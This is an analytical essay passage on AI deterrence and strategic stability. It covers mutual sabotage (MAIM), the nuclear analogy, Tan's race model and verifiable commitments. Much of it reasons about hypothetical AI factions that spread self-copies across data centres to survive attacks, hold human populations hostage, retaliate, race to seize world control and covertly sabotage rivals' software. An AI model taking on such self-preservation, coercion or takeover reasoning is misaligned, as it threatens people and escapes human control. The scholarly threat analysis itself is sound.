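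A reply posted beneath Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that they overstate these difficulties. According to the reply, today's largest projects are vulnerable, and governments that prefer stability could agree to keep them that way, for example by concentrating their computers in a few places. This would apply Schelling's idea that a country can reassure an enemy by leaving something undefended. Leaving computers undefended puts less at risk than leaving people undefended, but a government that expects to lose everything if it comes second has a strong reason to cheat.

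Others reject the threats themselves. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a commentary on the proposal, calls them "unilateral and coercive". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, replies that this confuses self-defence with aggression. Which description fits depends on whether the rival really is close to dominating everyone, which outside observers would find hardest to establish.

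MAIM is a plan for states, but it could affect whether AI factions ever appear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that a government under this kind of deterrence would want AI systems that could watch and resist a powerful adversary. Its engineers would have a reason to encourage these systems to seek power, which could make them harder to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also note that MAIM might give safety researchers more time, and they leave open which effect would be larger.

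### Retaliation after a first strike

Researchers disagree about how far the nuclear comparison applies to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the analogy point out that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, involves many private developers and changes quickly and unpredictably. Hatz thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail for AI. She selected works on how people should govern AI, so her review has little to do with AI systems as adversaries.

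Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They judge that competition between states over AI lacks four of them, including a clear red line and certainty about who attacked, and that the other three are doubtful. If AI factions threatened people, at least the red line would be clearer, because everyone can recognise the destruction of a city, while governments may disagree for months about whether a research project has gone too far.

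The most important feature of a stable balance is the ability to retaliate after a first strike. Hatz cites Baum and colleagues, who suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each could credibly threaten to retaliate for attacks on its essential computers. AI factions would have a great advantage here because they could copy themselves. Suppose a faction keeps 1,000 copies in different places, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the copies' fates are independent, the chance of destroying them all is about one in 23,000.

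The copies would probably not fail independently, because they would all run similar software, and a flaw the faction had not found might let an attacker disable them together. If there were a 5 per cent chance that the attacker knew of such a flaw, the risk of losing every copy would be at least 5 per cent, however many copies there were. The faction could reduce this risk by making its copies differ, but then they might start to disagree.

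A surviving copy could retaliate only if it also had computers to run on and control of weapons that had survived. The faction might eventually rebuild both, and its attacker could never be sure that no copy remained. That gives the attacker some reason to hesitate, although retaliation in the distant future is less frightening than a missile strike within half an hour.

Covert sabotage makes it harder to judge whether the ability to retaliate has survived. A government can see that an explosion has destroyed a silo, but a faction might not notice that a rival had altered its software to prevent retaliation. The faction could think itself safe when it was defenceless, or worry so much about hidden tampering that it attacked early, while it still trusted its weapons.

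### Knowing who attacked, and having time to find out

A threat to kill hostages works only if the holder knows whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and communications, and that a swarm of AI attackers might have no identifiable operator. They are discussing attacks on states, but an AI faction would have the same difficulty identifying its attacker.

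Suppose there are three factions and one is secretly attacked. It has a 90 per cent chance of retaliating, but it identifies the attacker correctly only 60 per cent of the time and otherwise blames the innocent faction. An attacker would then face a 54 per cent chance of punishment. A faction that did not attack would still face an 18 per cent chance of punishment if the other suspect had a 50 per cent chance of attacking. Not attacking would therefore reduce a faction's risk of punishment by only 36 percentage points, compared with 90 if everyone knew who had attacked. A faction that wanted its two rivals to fight could also attack one and leave evidence against the other.

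More time would help, and AI systems would use it better than people do. They could check an alarm against every other sensor in seconds, and they need not be tired, frightened or ashamed to back down. But a faction can't analyse evidence that has not arrived. If an attack could disable its computers in one second and confirmation took ten minutes, it would have to either react to an unconfirmed alarm or trust that something would survive. Its rival would also act quickly, so a crisis might end before any person could intervene.

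Calm reasoning does not guarantee restraint, either. In Kenneth Payne's simulated crises, AI models wrote careful assessments and still used nuclear weapons in most games, but the rules rewarded escalation.

### More parties and faster change

The Cold War had two main nuclear powers. There might be many more AI factions, because copying software is far easier than enriching uranium, and a faction could split if its copies came to disagree. Ten factions make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. If each pair had one chance in a thousand of fighting in a given year, and the chances were independent, the chance of at least one conflict that year would be about 4 per cent with ten factions and over 99 per cent with 100.

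Having many factions also weakens the leverage each one gets from its hostages. One faction may spare a population in return for peace, but another may then kill the same people in an unrelated quarrel. If the population's protector expects them to be killed anyway, it has less reason to make concessions. But the number of AI copies matters less than the number of different goals they have, since a million copies with the same goals might count as one party.

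Governments limited the number of nuclear powers partly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Hatz's account, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability between them would mean.

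Relative power could also change much faster than it did during the Cold War. A country with a lead in AI could use its systems to develop still better ones, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that rivals might find it practically impossible to catch up while this growth continued. If two AI factions started out equal, but one doubled its abilities every four months and the other every six, the faster one would be twice as capable as the other after a year and eight times as capable after three.

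The slower faction would then have a reason to fight at once. Suppose it would lose 60 units of value in a war now and 100 if its rival came to dominate it later. It does better to attack if it thinks domination is otherwise more than 60 per cent likely, even if its rival has no plan to strike first. The rival might sincerely promise to be generous, but it would need a way to bind itself to that promise after it had become much stronger.

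Equally matched AI factions would not necessarily be safer than unequal ones. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which technology races are particularly dangerous when competitors are closely matched, because each might still win. Hostages could make inequality less dangerous if the stronger faction cared about people. North Korea is far weaker than the United States, yet its threat to Seoul has helped to restrain Washington. A weak AI faction could similarly restrain a stronger rival if the rival could neither destroy its weapons nor protect the people they threatened.

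### When a disaster would strike both sides anyway

Even a disaster that both sides dread may fail to deter them. Tan shows this with a model of two governments racing to deploy artificial general intelligence. Let V be the value of winning and I the cost of deployment. Let π be the chance that the system is safe, D the loss each government suffers if it isn't, and S the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The leader can expect

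(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

and the follower can expect

SπV − (1 − π)D.

The possible disaster costs both governments the same, so it drops out when a government compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever

V > I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose I = 1, π = 0.5, D = 100 and the winner takes everything, so S = 0. Each government prefers to deploy first once the prize is worth more than 2, but deployment is worth the risk only if the prize is worth more than 102. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because governments in it race to deploy even though they expect deployment to make them worse off. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the upper limit would rise to 1,002 and the lower limit would still be 2.

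Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff. A government that trusts its second-strike capability can wait and survive, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. In the race, waiting protects nobody, because the rival's mistake would be as deadly as one's own. The people are not hostages in Schelling's sense, since they face the same danger however their government behaves.

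The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the government does not. If both could hold back, neither would cause the disaster. Tan mentions a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the choice governments face before a race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from a disaster exceeds what the winner would gain. The two models are consistent, because a shared danger can keep governments from starting a race but may not stop them once each is sure that the other won't stop.

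Tan's players are states, but two AI factions could be in the same position. Each might consider seizing control of the world, knowing that the attempt could wreck the factories and power stations they both need. If each expected the other to try, the shared danger would deter neither. If the factions did not care about people, D would also exclude all human deaths.

Caring about people could make the race worse. Suppose each government believes its own system has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40 per cent chance. With D at 100, deploying first seems to reduce the expected loss by 10, far more than the cost of 1. Each would then deploy even if winning were worth nothing. Two AI factions that both wanted to protect humanity could do the same if each thought the other careless.

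### Promises that a rival can check

AI systems might be better than governments at making promises that others can verify, because a system could let its rival examine the code that governs its decisions. It might prove in advance that it will retaliate if attacked and otherwise keep the peace. This would remove the old doubt about whether a ruined country would still retaliate.

The rival would have to understand the code, and people cannot yet reliably predict a large AI system's behavior by inspecting it. The rival would also have to be sure it had seen every copy, because a faction could reveal one copy that always keeps its promises and hide another that does not.

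Reliable promises can also make conflict worse. Clifton's agenda treats the ability to make credible commitments as important for threats as well as cooperation. Suppose two factions each irrevocably commit to fight unless they get 60 per cent of some resource. Their demands add up to 120 per cent, so they fight. Either faction would have gained if it alone had committed, so both have a reason to commit quickly, before learning what the other has done.

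Specially designed chips might give states some of the benefit. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers using them to assure other governments that a country's AI work will not undermine their nuclear deterrents or greatly change the balance of power. Such guarantees would help most with fast changes in power, if every important project used the chips and nobody found a way around them.

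Tan expects verification to calm a race while both sides are far from the finish. Near the end it could have the opposite effect, because a government that can see it is about to lose may rush out an unsafe system. Tan would therefore combine verification with an agreement to share the prize. In the example with D at 100, removing the incentive to deploy too early would require promising the loser about 49.5 per cent of the prize. AI factions could in principle divide resources the same way, but they would need to trust the winner to hand over the promised share.

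### Losses that fall on people alone

Most leaders of nuclear powers live in the countries they govern, and a nuclear war would probably kill their families and destroy their power even if they survived in a bunker. An AI faction might have no such connection with the people around it, since its copies could run in remote, well-protected data centres with their own power stations.

Suppose each faction values its computers at 100, and a conflict would destroy 5 per cent of them and leave a billion people without electricity and clean water. If neither faction cares about people, each expects to lose 5, so a gain of 6 is enough to make the conflict worthwhile. The balance between the factions could also stay stable while one of them took over farmland or water that people needed, because its rival would have no reason to object.

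Some RAND researchers want to make states less vulnerable instead of threatening sabotage. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Both papers are about competition between governments.

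Faster vaccines, local power supplies and stores of food could also make people harder to kill. If each faction protected a different population, these measures might weaken the balance between the factions, as shelters and missile defences could between the superpowers. If neither faction cared about people, the measures would not weaken deterrence, because threats against those people would not have deterred either faction in the first place.
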